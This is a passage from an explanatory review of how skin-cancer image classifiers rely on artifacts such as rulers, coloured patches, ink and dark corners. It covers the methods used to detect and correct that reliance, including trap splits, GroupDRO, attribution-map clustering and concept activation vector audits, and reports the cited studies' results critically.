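| Gel borders | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Rulers | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Patches | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The real trap split is milder than the invented one, in which the correlation would be 0.6 in training and −0.6 in testing. It also fails to reverse the correlation for two of the seven artifacts. The correlation for gel bubbles barely changes, and patches remain associated with benign lesions in both training and testing, as they must if almost no melanoma has one.

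In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues trained Inception-v4, the same type of network as in the erasure experiment, on a trap split of the 2018 images. Its AUC on the trap test was 0.526, compared with 0.863 on a random split. A smaller network, ResNet-18, got 0.447, slightly worse than guessing. On the Atlas's dermoscopic images, which come from a different source, the two reached 0.785 and 0.722. Both had therefore learned something about lesions, and they did far worse when the link between artifacts and diagnosis was reversed than when the images came from a new source.

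A collapse of this kind is strong evidence of reliance, but the trap changes which lesions are in the test set rather than intervening on the images. Melanomas without rulers or dark corners may come from other clinics or be harder to recognise. The procedure also shifts several artifacts at once, so you can't tell from a low score which one is responsible.

### Why unlearning did not help

The 2020 study then tried to remove the reliance with a method called Learning Not To Learn. The network first learns to diagnose lesions in the usual way. Next, seven small classifiers each learn to detect one artifact from the network's internal features. Their training signal goes back into the main network with its sign reversed, so the features become less useful for detecting artifacts while the network keeps learning to diagnose.

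| Network | Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | ordinary training | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | averaged background | 0.558 | 0.724 | not tested |
| ResNet-152 | unlearning | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

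Unlearning left both networks near chance on the trap test. The largest apparent gain, from 0.634 to 0.701 on the Atlas's clinical images, compares two different networks, because the table has no ordinary ResNet-152. In the like-for-like comparison, ResNet-18 improved by two to seven points on each test. The benefit on outside images is small but real, so the title's "Not So Fast" is perhaps slightly too negative.

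Bissoto and colleagues concluded that artifacts and diagnosis are too entangled in the network's features for this method to separate. Averaging the background can't solve the problem, because hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion. They also report no success using the larger ISIC 2019 set with machine-made artifact labels, using deeper artifact classifiers, or attaching those classifiers later in the network.

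Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, object that the study ran all seven artifact classifiers together and never individually. One of them may have spoiled the result for the rest, or they may have interfered with each other. The criticism is fair, and the 2020 results can't rule out either problem. Gel bubbles and ink, whose correlations were near zero, would be obvious ones to leave out.

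### Artifact combinations as training environments

The 2022 study dropped unlearning and used GroupDRO instead. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, whereas GroupDRO divides the images into groups (often called environments) and minimises the error on the group where the model does worst.

An invented dataset illustrates why GroupDRO could work. It contains 400 melanomas with a ruler, 100 melanomas without, 100 moles with a ruler and 400 moles without. A rule that predicts melanoma whenever a ruler is present is wrong on both groups of 100, so its average error is 20% and its worst-group error is 100%. A rule based on the lesion itself is wrong a quarter of the time in every group, so both its errors are 25%. Ordinary training minimises average error and therefore favours the ruler rule, while GroupDRO minimises worst-group error and favours the lesion rule.

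Seven artifacts, each present or absent, give 128 combinations, and each combination can occur with melanoma or a benign lesion, which makes 256 possible groups. Over 90 of these groups contained training images. Bissoto and colleagues added a second step, NoiseCrop, for test images only. It replaces everything outside a rough outline of the lesion with random noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame.

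On the full trap split of ISIC 2019, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.58, GroupDRO 0.68, and GroupDRO with NoiseCrop 0.74. Another robust training method, which needs no artifact labels and suppresses the most predictive features, reached 0.59.

Most of that gain does not need GroupDRO. The ordinary network went from 0.58 to over 0.72 when the researchers applied NoiseCrop to the test images. This is the closest the 2022 study comes to an intervention, since the network and the lesions stay the same and only the images change. The result implies that the network had already learned useful lesion features but the background was overriding them. However, NoiseCrop removes artifacts, healthy skin and lesion size together, so the result doesn't show which of them had lowered performance.

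The group also chose the training settings using validation images with the same bias as the training set, which is realistic because a developer would not have an unbiased set. The pipeline would have reached 0.77 with settings chosen using the test data. At low bias, where artifacts are still useful clues in the test set, GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training.

### Results on outside test sets

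The group then tested the networks on four sets from outside ISIC 2019: PH2, the dermoscopic and clinical halves of Derm7pt, and PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs of skin lesions. Here the results were mixed:

| Test set | GroupDRO alone | GroupDRO with NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|
| PH2 | better than ordinary training at every bias level | worse |
| PAD-UFES-20 | no consistent pattern given | consistently better |
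| Derm7pt, clinical | better only after heavily biased training | worse |
| Derm7pt, dermoscopic | no gain | worse |

Bissoto and colleagues count the method as beating the baseline on three test sets out of four. That count uses the best variant for each set, but no single variant won on every set, and a clinic would have to choose one in advance.

They argue that the corrected networks had learned to ignore particular artifacts and had not come to rely more on medical signs. The dark corners in PH2 and the ink in PAD-UFES-20 also occur in the training images. Derm7pt has few dark corners, and its rulers look different from those in the training images. The gains tend to be larger where the test and training images share artifacts, though four test sets are too few to be sure. *EPVT* (2023), a later method that also groups training images by artifact type, outperformed its competitors on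 four outside datasets and six biased ISIC sets.

The group also made attribution maps of malignant images from the trap test. The maps for ordinary networks often highlighted a ruler where those for the GroupDRO network highlighted the lesion, though the reverse also happened in a smaller number of cases. The group says it hand-picked the examples, so the maps illustrate the correction but do not measure its effect.

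NoiseCrop's failure on three of the four outside sets is harder to interpret. The noise may have disrupted networks not trained on it, though it caused no such trouble on ISIC 2019. Bissoto and colleagues think it more plausible that the uncensored networks were still relying on unlabelled background clues, in which case their better scores on PH2 and Derm7pt are too optimistic.

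## Stickers, plasters and other artifacts found by grouping attribution maps

Almost no melanoma in the ISIC images has a coloured patch beside it, so even the Campinas trap split could not show how a classifier would treat a melanoma with a patch. Testing this requires making images that contain both.

### Patches pasted beside cancers

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, made attribution maps for ISIC Archive images. Elliptical coloured patches appeared in 8,973 of their 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of their 2,506 malignant ones. They retrained the final layers of VGG16, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs, to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and counted a score above 0.4 as malignant.

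They then replaced the patches in benign test images with skin, using an inpainting network, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. They also pasted patches cut from benign images into malignant test images. They discarded the edited images where the pasted patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492 images.

| Edit to the test images | Measure | Original network | Network retrained without patches |
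|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | Specificity | 99.9% → 78.8% | 99.9% → 99.3% |
| Patch pasted into malignant images | Sensitivity | 88.6% → 19.1% | 83.9% → 51.2% |

With a patch in the picture, the original network flagged about 69 of the 361 cancers, down from about 320. The 251 it lost are 69.5% of all 361 images and 78% of the cancers it had caught before. (The paper's text gives 69.5% for the latter group, which its own sensitivity figures contradict.)

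The editing itself does not explain these changes. When the researchers painted skin over the area where a patch had been inserted, the large drops did not appear. Painting skin over random areas of patch-free images tended to leave the malignancy score unchanged or lower it slightly, whereas painting skin over a patch raised the score in 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.27 on average.

The experiment also shows that simply comparing images with and without patches would have overstated the patches' effect. The original network's specificity was 99.9% on benign images with a patch and 53.7% on those without, a gap of 46 points, but removing the patches lowered specificity by only 21 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from the lesions themselves, and Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to accompany the more obviously benign ones.

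To correct this, they inpainted the patches in the training images and retrained the network. On the full test set, sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 86.8% and specificity rose from 75.0% to 77.5%. The new network's predictions barely changed when a patch was removed from a benign image, but pasting one beside a cancer still lowered sensitivity by about 33 percentage points.

That remaining reaction is odd, because the training images no longer contained patches. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the network responded unreliably to patches because they had become unfamiliar. Traces that survived the inpainting could also contribute. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a network can react strongly to an artifact that it never had the chance to associate with a diagnosis. The same may be true of the Heidelberg ink.

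### A penalty on attribution

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) had already tried a correction that changes the training instead of the images. It relies on attribution, an estimate of how much each region of an image contributed to one prediction. An attribution map shows these estimates as a heat map over the image.

Their method splits the network's score into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the part due to everything else. Ordinary training minimises the prediction error. Rieger and colleagues minimised

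prediction error + λ × (size of the patch pixels' contribution),

so the network pays a price whenever a patch affects its score, and λ sets the price.

The method requires the location of the patches. To find them, a program divided each image into segments of similar colour and selected those that differed markedly from "the typical caucasian skin tone". This rule would probably work badly on darker skin. Nauta and colleagues reused the resulting masks and found that some did not cover the whole patch.

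On test images without patches, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, while leaving the patched images out of the training data gave 0.88. An older method, which penalises the gradient at the patch, gave 0.75, although memory limits restricted how much the researchers could tune it. On all test images, the researchers' own penalty raised the AUC from 0.93 to 0.94.

These gains are small, but the test could hardly have shown larger ones because it included no malignant images with patches, the case in which Nauta and colleagues' network missed most cancers. Heat maps of the corrected network did show less importance on the patches. Neither group tested its correction on external data.

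### Grouping thousands of maps

Both teams knew about the patches before they started, but attribution maps can also expose artifacts that nobody suspected, provided someone looks at enough maps. Pewton and colleagues describe earlier work in which the heat maps of ISIC-trained networks often highlighted air pockets, hair, immersion fluid and rulers. But in a dataset as large as ISIC 2019, anyone reading the maps one at a time will easily miss a feature that matters in one image in a hundred.

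Spectral relevance analysis sorts the maps first. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and it exposed a horse detector that relied on photographers' watermarks. It works as follows:

1. Choose one diagnosis, such as melanoma, and collect its images. With several diagnoses together, the clusters may simply reproduce the diagnoses.
2. Compute an attribution map for each image. The usual technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score for the chosen diagnosis and divides it among the units of the layer below according to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.
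3. Shrink each map to a coarse grid.
4. Measure how much each pair of maps differs, and let a clustering algorithm group the similar ones.
5. Look at the images in each cluster, especially clusters that lie apart from the rest.

Suppose the grid has only three cells, for the left, middle and right of the picture. Two ordinary melanomas have the maps (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), with most of the attribution on the lesion in the middle. A melanoma with a ruler on the left has the map (0.9, 0.1, 0). Cosine distance is 0 for maps with the same pattern and 1 for maps with nothing in common. The distance is 0.01 between the two ordinary pictures and 0.77 between the first of them and the ruler picture, so the ruler picture falls outside the main group.

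Another picture, with its ruler on the right, has the map (0, 0.1, 0.9). Its distance from the other ruler picture is 0.99, which is further than either is from an ordinary melanoma. Clustering pixel maps therefore works only for artifacts that tend to appear in the same place.

Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, clustered the attribution inside the network instead. A middle layer has hundreds of channels, each of which responds to some pattern. A channel that responds to ruler marks can receive high attribution in two pictures with rulers in different places, and reducing each channel's attribution to a single number removes the ruler's position. They also ranked the diagnoses by how cleanly their clusters separate, so that a person knows which to inspect first.

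The algorithm cannot distinguish an artifact from a medical sign. A person looks at the images in a cluster, identifies what they share and where their maps are bright, and judges whether that feature is related to disease. An isolated cluster may come from a valid sign that the network seldom uses. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* therefore recommends that developers and medical experts make the judgement together.

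### What turned up in ISIC 2019

A Berlin group has applied these methods to several networks trained on ISIC 2019. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found an isolated cluster of pictures with plasters in a VGG-16 network. They found rulers and ink by looking instead at the image regions that mattered most to individual channels. In a second dataset, of children's hand X-rays, this channel-based method showed that a network relied on the "L" that radiographers place beside a left hand, which clustering had missed.

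The 2025 study examined a ResNet-50 one diagnosis at a time. It grouped channels as well as images, placing two channels close together if they mattered for the same images or responded to similar patterns.

| Diagnosis | Found by grouping images | Found by grouping channels |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | rulers, black circles from the microscope | rulers, white hair, bluish tint |
| Mole | plasters, reddened skin | plasters, rulers, white hairs or lines |
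| Benign keratosis | camera reflections, ink | camera reflections, rulers |

Plasters, redness and reflections each appeared under the diagnosis they are associated with in the dataset. More surprisingly, ink appears to support a benign diagnosis in this network, whereas in Heidelberg it made a different network classify moles as malignant. Differences in training data could explain the contrast, but a cluster only suggests how ink affects the diagnosis, and confirming the direction of the effect would require a test with added ink.

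The bluish tint shows how hard it can be for a person to judge whether a feature is an artifact. The 2025 study treats the tint as one, but blue can also be a medical sign. A channel that responds to blue might be detecting a camera's colour cast, the pigment of real melanomas, or both.

### From a cluster to labels for the whole dataset

A cluster yields some images with an artifact, which the 2025 study used as a starting point for labelling the rest. It fitted a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with the artifact from images without it. Each unlabelled image x then gets the score

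s(x) = h · a(x),

where a(x) is the list of the image's activations in one layer and h is the CAV. The score is high when the activations lie far along the artifact's direction. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and fits the CAV again, and repeats this until the labels stop changing.

This score ranked images with a known ruler above those without almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every layer tested. Average precision, which falls when images without a ruler rank near the top, was between 0.85 and 0.93, compared with at most 0.70 for the best single channel. The test labels for rulers and plasters came from Anders and colleagues, who had used attribution clusters to find affected images, so the comparison may favour methods that use a network's internals.

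Some of the highest-scoring images that supposedly had no artifact contained a ruler the annotators had missed or barely visible ink. The older ISIC 2019 labels may have similar omissions, which would help explain why they include so few rulers.

A high score does not prove reliance, and neither did the Campinas detection results. Rane and colleagues found that concept activation vectors (CAVs) assigned importance to inserted artifacts that were absent from a skin-lesion classifier's training data.

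### Pasting the finds back into test images

Pahde and colleagues used their concept activation vectors (CAVs) to locate ink, plasters and rulers, then cut them out and pasted them into the test images. VGG-16 chose the correct diagnosis out of eight for 80.1% of the unedited images. Accuracy fell to 71.8% with ink, 71.5% with plasters and 68.7% with rulers. The experiment intervenes on the images directly, but the researchers point out that a pasted object can also hide part of the lesion.

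They then corrected the network for one artifact after another. Each step retrained only the last layer, with a penalty on the gradient at the artifact's location. This older method had done badly for Rieger and colleagues, but they used a version adapted for stability.

| Artifact | Share of attribution on it, before → after | Accuracy with it pasted in, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 18.4% → 14.6% | 71.8% → 72.4% |
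| Plasters | 45.5% → 15.7% | 71.5% → 74.5% |
| Rulers | 24.2% → 8.5% | 68.7% → 71.8% |

Accuracy on unedited images stayed at about 80%, and the plaster images no longer formed a cluster. Attribution on plasters fell by two thirds, but the network recovered only three of the nearly nine points of accuracy it had lost because of plasters. In two other networks, no method tried against plasters recovered a full point.

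Some of the remaining loss may come from covered lesions, which no correction could repair. Even so, the maps improved much more than the predictions. Pewton and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier work, in which removing dark corners moved the heat maps strongly towards the lesion but left accuracy about the same. A developer who judged a correction by its heat maps would overestimate how much it improved the predictions.

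The 2025 study tested corrections for skin images only on a planted artifact, a black circle like the rim of a microscope's view, added to 20% of the melanoma training images. It compared three main approaches: penalising the gradient on the circle's pixels, penalising the network's sensitivity along the circle's CAV, and deleting activation along the CAV without retraining. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy when every test image has the circle.

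| Network | No correction | Penalty on pixels | Penalty along the CAV | Deletion along the CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.87, 0.28 | 0.84, 0.51 | 0.86, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.59 |
| Vision transformer | 0.81, 0.27 | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.81, 0.30 |

The uncorrected networks relied on the circle. No single correction was best for all three networks, and both CAV methods barely helped the vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small tiles. Deletion halved VGG-16's accuracy on clean images, but a variant that deletes only when the artifact seems to be present avoided this loss. Neither Berlin study tested a corrected skin classifier on images from outside ISIC 2019.

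### Channels with names

A network can have thousands of channels, too many for a doctor to inspect. SemanticLens, a tool that Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, collects the image regions that activate each channel most strongly and passes them to a model that matches images with text. An auditor can then search the channels by typing a word such as "ruler".

It has been used to audit melanoma classifiers against the ABCDE rule, the checklist of asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution that doctors use for suspicious moles. This kind of search can separate channels that match a medical criterion from channels that match plasters or rulers. Two of the criteria fit badly, though, because one photograph cannot show evolution over time, and diameter is hard to judge without a known magnification or a ruler, which auditors class as an artifact. A channel's name is also only a hypothesis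 until an intervention confirms it.

### Several patterns behind one suspect

A shortcut can look different from one image to another. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) presents a way to split one shortcut into several recurring patterns. Unlike spectral relevance analysis, the method requires the auditor to name a suspected shortcut first. For ISIC 2019, this was the collection an image came from, HAM10000 or BCN20000.

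The audited network was trained on 2,000 moles from HAM10000 and 2,000 melanomas from Barcelona, but only 500 melanomas from HAM10000 and 500 moles from Barcelona, so that the source collection would help predict the diagnosis. Two comparison networks were trained on roughly balanced data, one to predict the diagnosis and the other to identify the collection, which it did with 99% accuracy.

For each test image, the method computes an attribution map from all three networks, divides the maps into a grid and ranks the cells. It then tests whether the audited network's ranking agrees with that of the collection-naming network, after subtracting what the balanced diagnosis network explains. The cells that support this agreement form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the collection-naming and balanced diagnosis networks gives a map of evidence for the diagnosis. The method groups the pairs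 of maps into eight patterns, and a person inspects typical images from each.

The audited networks relied on the collection. On a balanced test set, the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of diagnosis and collection was 38 points for a vision transformer and 14 for its balanced counterpart. For a ResNet-50, the gaps were 25 and 11 points.

The attribution maps were less convincing. On ISIC 2019, the shortcut regions varied from group to group, and some overlapped the lesion. Covering the regions the maps marked as the ResNet-50's evidence for the diagnosis lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while covering random regions lowered it by 3.6, so the maps had not identified the regions that network relied on.

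The study's best single intervention inside the networks damped the shortcut regions and amplified the diagnostic ones. It narrowed the vision transformer's gap by 7.4 points on average. The ResNet-50's gap narrowed by 1.0 point, less than the variation between training runs. The groups were more useful for choosing images to check. In all five datasets, the fifth of images ranked riskiest using the groups contained well over a fifth of the errors.

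### Features without a location, and features that are everywhere

Achara and colleagues think that colour calibration, resolution and texture probably reveal which collection an image came from. Image shape may contribute too. The HAM10000 images measure 600 × 450 pixels and the Barcelona ones 1024 × 1024, and they resized both to a square. If they did not crop the images first, every HAM10000 lesion came out slightly squeezed. Such clues are spread over the whole image, so an attribution map has no particular place to highlight.

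Grouping attributions inside the network can still pick up some diffuse features, such as reddened skin and a bluish tint in ISIC 2019. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, chest X-rays that the researchers had artificially brightened formed their own clear cluster. But the brightness was not apparent in the images that activated the relevant channels, so a person would have had to notice it by comparing the cluster with other X-rays. A subtle colour cast in dermoscopic images would be even harder to notice.

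Diffuse features are also hard to correct because there are no particular pixels to penalise, and deleting the feature's direction inside the network may remove useful information too. Deleting the brightness direction lowered one network's accuracy on clean X-rays from 0.81 to 0.72. In skin images, the same channels may represent both the colours of a melanoma and ordinary variation in skin tone.

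Auditors can also miss artifacts because they are very common. When the 2025 study added static to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis, the affected recordings still formed a cluster, but within the main body of data. An auditor who inspected only the outliers could similarly miss the coloured patches present in 46% of the benign images that Nauta and colleagues used.

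## Concept activation vectors tested with dermatologists' criteria

After attribution maps are clustered, a person has to name the patterns found. In an audit with concept activation vectors (CAVs), the auditor first chooses a concept, such as "ruler" or "blue-white veil", then measures whether the network's score for a diagnosis responds to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs for this kind of test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and the Berlin group later used them to find more images with a known artifact. Dermatology suits the method because doctors already describe lesions with named criteria, and some datasets have labels for them.

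### From example images to a score

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) has five steps:

1. Collect images that contain the concept, and random images for contrast. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30.
2. Pass both sets through the trained network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The CAV, v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept.
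4. For each image x of one class, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v. Here a(x) is the image's activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for the class. If S(x) is positive, a small step along v raises that score.
5. Divide the number of images with a positive S(x) by the number of images in the class. The result is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). A melanoma image with the gradient (2, −1) has a derivative of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and another with the gradient (0.5, −1) has a derivative of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If 42 of 50 melanoma images have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 42/50 = 0.84.

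The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the directional derivative is positive, so a derivative of 0.0004 counts as much as one of 0.4. A score of 0.84 means that the concept raises the model's output for the class in 84% of the images, not that it accounts for 84% of the diagnosis.

Any two sets of images will yield a vector, even if they don't differ in any meaningful way. Auditors therefore compare a concept's score with the scores of vectors built from random images. If the random vectors averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a concept score of 0.84 would be more than four standard deviations above that average. If the random vectors scored anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the same 0.84 would mean little.

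Kim and colleagues typically retrain the vector 500 times against different random images and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried TCAV's t-test on two pairings with no obvious link, colour with aprons and texture with great white sharks. The result was significant every time, because the test underestimates how widely random vectors' scores vary. A test that shuffles the concept labels and recomputes the scores gave no false positives after correction for multiple testing.

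TCAV measures how the classifier's output responds to a change in the network's activations, not in the image. Unless the concept vector moves the activations the way a real ruler does, the result is not evidence that adding a ruler would raise the melanoma score.

Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong. They measured how much the networks relied on the captions by testing them on pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from attribution maps were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Captions are a reasonable proxy for rulers, but the researchers could isolate a caption by scrambling all the pixels outside it in the concept images, which can't be done for a pattern inside a mole.

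### The criteria used as concepts

The seven-point checklist scores seven features visible through a dermatoscope. The major criteria, worth two points each, are an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. The minor criteria, worth one point each, are irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, irregular blotches of pigment, and regression. A total of three or more suggests melanoma.

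*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) used five of these structures, leaving out blood vessels and blotches. The counts below are for the 823 images it used from Derm7pt and the 200 from PH2.

| Criterion | Appearance | Usual reading | Derm7pt | PH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | grid of pigmented lines | even grid: mole; uneven grid: possible melanoma | 335 typical, 216 atypical | 84 typical, 116 atypical |
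| Streaks | lines running outwards at the lesion's edge | regular: benign; irregular: melanoma | 96 regular, 237 irregular | 30, not divided |
| Dots and globules | small spots of pigment | regular: benign; irregular: melanoma | 300 regular, 390 irregular | 54 regular, 59 irregular |
| Blue-white veil | structureless blue area with a whitish haze | melanoma | 182 | 36 |
| Regression | areas whiter than the surrounding skin, or fine grey-blue dots | melanoma | 233 | 25 |

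PH2 also has labels for asymmetry and the number of colours in the lesion. The criteria are matters of judgement, and doctors often disagree on them. Many unusual-looking but harmless moles also have an atypical network.

### A three-class network that seemed to agree with doctors

Lucieri and colleagues audited one of the seven networks that made up the Campinas laboratory's entry in the 2017 ISIC challenge. The network classified lesions as moles, melanomas or seborrheic keratoses. They trained 20 vectors per concept on different samples, all in a single intermediate layer. For comparison, they trained 50 vectors on ISIC images with arbitrary labels, using only lesions that were neither moles nor melanomas.

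For moles and melanomas, the scores matched the textbook criteria. With the Derm7pt vectors, a typical network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules counted towards "mole" and against "melanoma". The irregular forms, the veil and regression counted towards "melanoma" and against "mole". In PH2, asymmetry along two axes and the presence of three or more colours also counted towards melanoma. Several PH2 vectors detected their own concept little better than chance, and the researchers dropped those below 55% accuracy.

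Most of the signs of melanoma also counted towards a classification of seborrheic keratosis, which is benign. Lucieri and colleagues cite an earlier study that found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in pigmented seborrheic keratoses, which may explain part of the result. But neither concept set included any seborrheic keratoses, so the vectors had only separated some moles and melanomas from others. With three classes, a direction that lowers the score for moles can raise the scores for both melanoma and seborrheic keratosis.

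The same objection applies to the melanoma result. Irregular criteria are more common in melanomas, and the network's activations separate melanomas from moles because its developers trained it to do that. A linear classifier trained to detect irregular streaks could therefore beat chance by detecting melanomas instead. The resulting vector would raise the melanoma score even if the network didn't use streaks. The random vectors don't rule this out, since their arbitrary labels had no connection with melanoma. A stricter test would train the vector on melanomas alone, with and without streaks.

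The evidence shows that the network's melanoma score rises along directions that correlate with dermatologists' criteria. Lucieri and colleagues went further than this evidence supports, concluding that the network uses disease-related concepts much as dermatologists do, and the survey *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) repeats their conclusion.

### Rulers and dark corners as concepts

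In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019, where it reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. They then trained concept activation vectors for 12 medical concepts from Derm7pt and for three artifacts they had labelled by hand: rulers, dark corners and dark borders (blacked-out rectangles). Each concept had 70 example images.

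With random images as the contrast, the vectors identified artifacts with 80–90% accuracy but medical criteria with only 50–65%, where 50% is chance. Using images labelled "absent" as the contrast raised accuracy on the criteria to 60–75%, but it also made vectors with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular blood vessels, resemble each other, probably because they shared the same contrast images.

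Even so, the irregular criteria had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores looked much the same whether the vectors detected the criteria at near-chance accuracy or somewhat better. Agreement with dermatology is therefore weaker evidence that a network is valid, because vectors that barely detect a criterion can produce the same agreement. Nicolson and colleagues judged that neither set of medical vectors gave meaningful scores.

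The artifact results were inconclusive for a different reason. Most scores were not significant at first, but randomly flipping the example images, so that an artifact did not always lie on the same side, improved the vectors and made more scores significant. The new scores gave weak evidence of sensitivity to dark corners. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another, although the two vectors were almost equally accurate. Testing a single layer, as Lucieri and colleagues did, would have hidden this contradiction.

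### Telling a network to ignore a concept

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, used concept vectors both to audit networks and to correct them. They represented each image by its scores along 17 vectors: 12 medical criteria from Derm7pt, plus dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. A small final layer turned these scores into a diagnosis. A person could then write a rule such as "never use dark corners", which added a training penalty whenever the diagnosis depended on that concept.

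To test the rules, they built five datasets from ISIC images. In each training set, every image of one class had the artifact, but in the test set the artifact was no longer linked to class. The table gives accuracy on the test sets, which contained equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions.

| Artifact, and the class that had it in training | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | Concept scores with rule |
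|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hair, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

Converting the network to named concepts did not help by itself. The rule raised accuracy on melanomas from 23.5% to 85.0% for dark corners and made a substantial difference for hair. The gain for rulers was smaller than the variation between training runs. These datasets are an extreme case, since real artifacts correlate only weakly with the diagnosis.

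### Skin colour as a concept

Yan and colleagues also treated dark skin as a concept to ignore. They started from DeepDerm, a network trained on clinical images to separate malignant from benign lesions, trained it further on Fitzpatrick17k, and tested it on the external DDI images. With the rule to ignore dark skin, AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.600 on the darkest skin types and from 0.641 to 0.653 on the lightest.

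Both gains are about the size of the variation between runs. Since performance on light skin improved too, the rule may have helped in some way unrelated to skin tone. The corrected network still did worst on dark skin.

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) uses concept vectors to explain individual mistakes. The method looks for a small combination of concept vectors that corrects the answer when added to or subtracted from a misclassified image's activations. It cannot add a concept that is already present. For a classifier trained on Fitzpatrick17k, the concepts included dark skin, hair and zoom. *SkinCon* (2023) applies the same method to DeepDerm's mistakes, using concepts that dermatologists labelled, such as ulcers and fragile tissue.

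The result is a hypothesis about one image. If subtracting "dark skin" corrects a diagnosis, the next step is to change the skin tone in the photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes. In their experiments, Abid and colleagues also discarded any concept whose vector was less than 70% accurate on held-out images, a threshold that many of Nicolson's medical vectors would not have met.

### When a vector stands for something else

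Even a highly accurate CAV may not point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two units. A ruler raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while redness, which varies from image to image, raises both equally. Subtracting the second unit from the first detects a ruler best because the redness cancels out. The CAV therefore points along (1, −1), although a ruler moves the activations along (1, 0).

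Now suppose the melanoma score falls as the second unit rises and does not depend on the first. Its gradient is (0, −1), so its derivative along (1, −1) is positive for every image. The TCAV score for rulers is therefore 1.0, the maximum, even though adding a ruler to an image would not change the melanoma score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, showed that this happens in real networks. They trained networks on ISIC 2019 after adding a timestamp to 1% of its melanoma images, and found the true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without the stamp. Ordinary CAVs separated stamped from unstamped images better, but a simpler vector, the difference between the two groups' average activations, was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. In the invented example, that vector would be (1, 0), and the derivative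 would correctly be zero.

Concepts that occur together cause a related problem. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles could be red. A network trained to find striped triangles had a high TCAV score for "red" as well as for "striped" and "triangle". It found every striped triangle in the test images, so it probably wasn't using red. Irregular streaks, irregular globules and a blue-white veil can also appear together in melanomas, so a network that relied on only one might have high scores for all three.

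The choice of audit images also matters. Rane and colleagues audited a network for a black microscope rim, an artifact missing from its training data. They kept the network fixed and changed only the audit images, increasing the rim's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Importance scores based on CAVs stayed high and fluctuated. Their own method, which accounts for all the concepts and the diagnosis together, gave the rim less than 1% importance in the last two layers.

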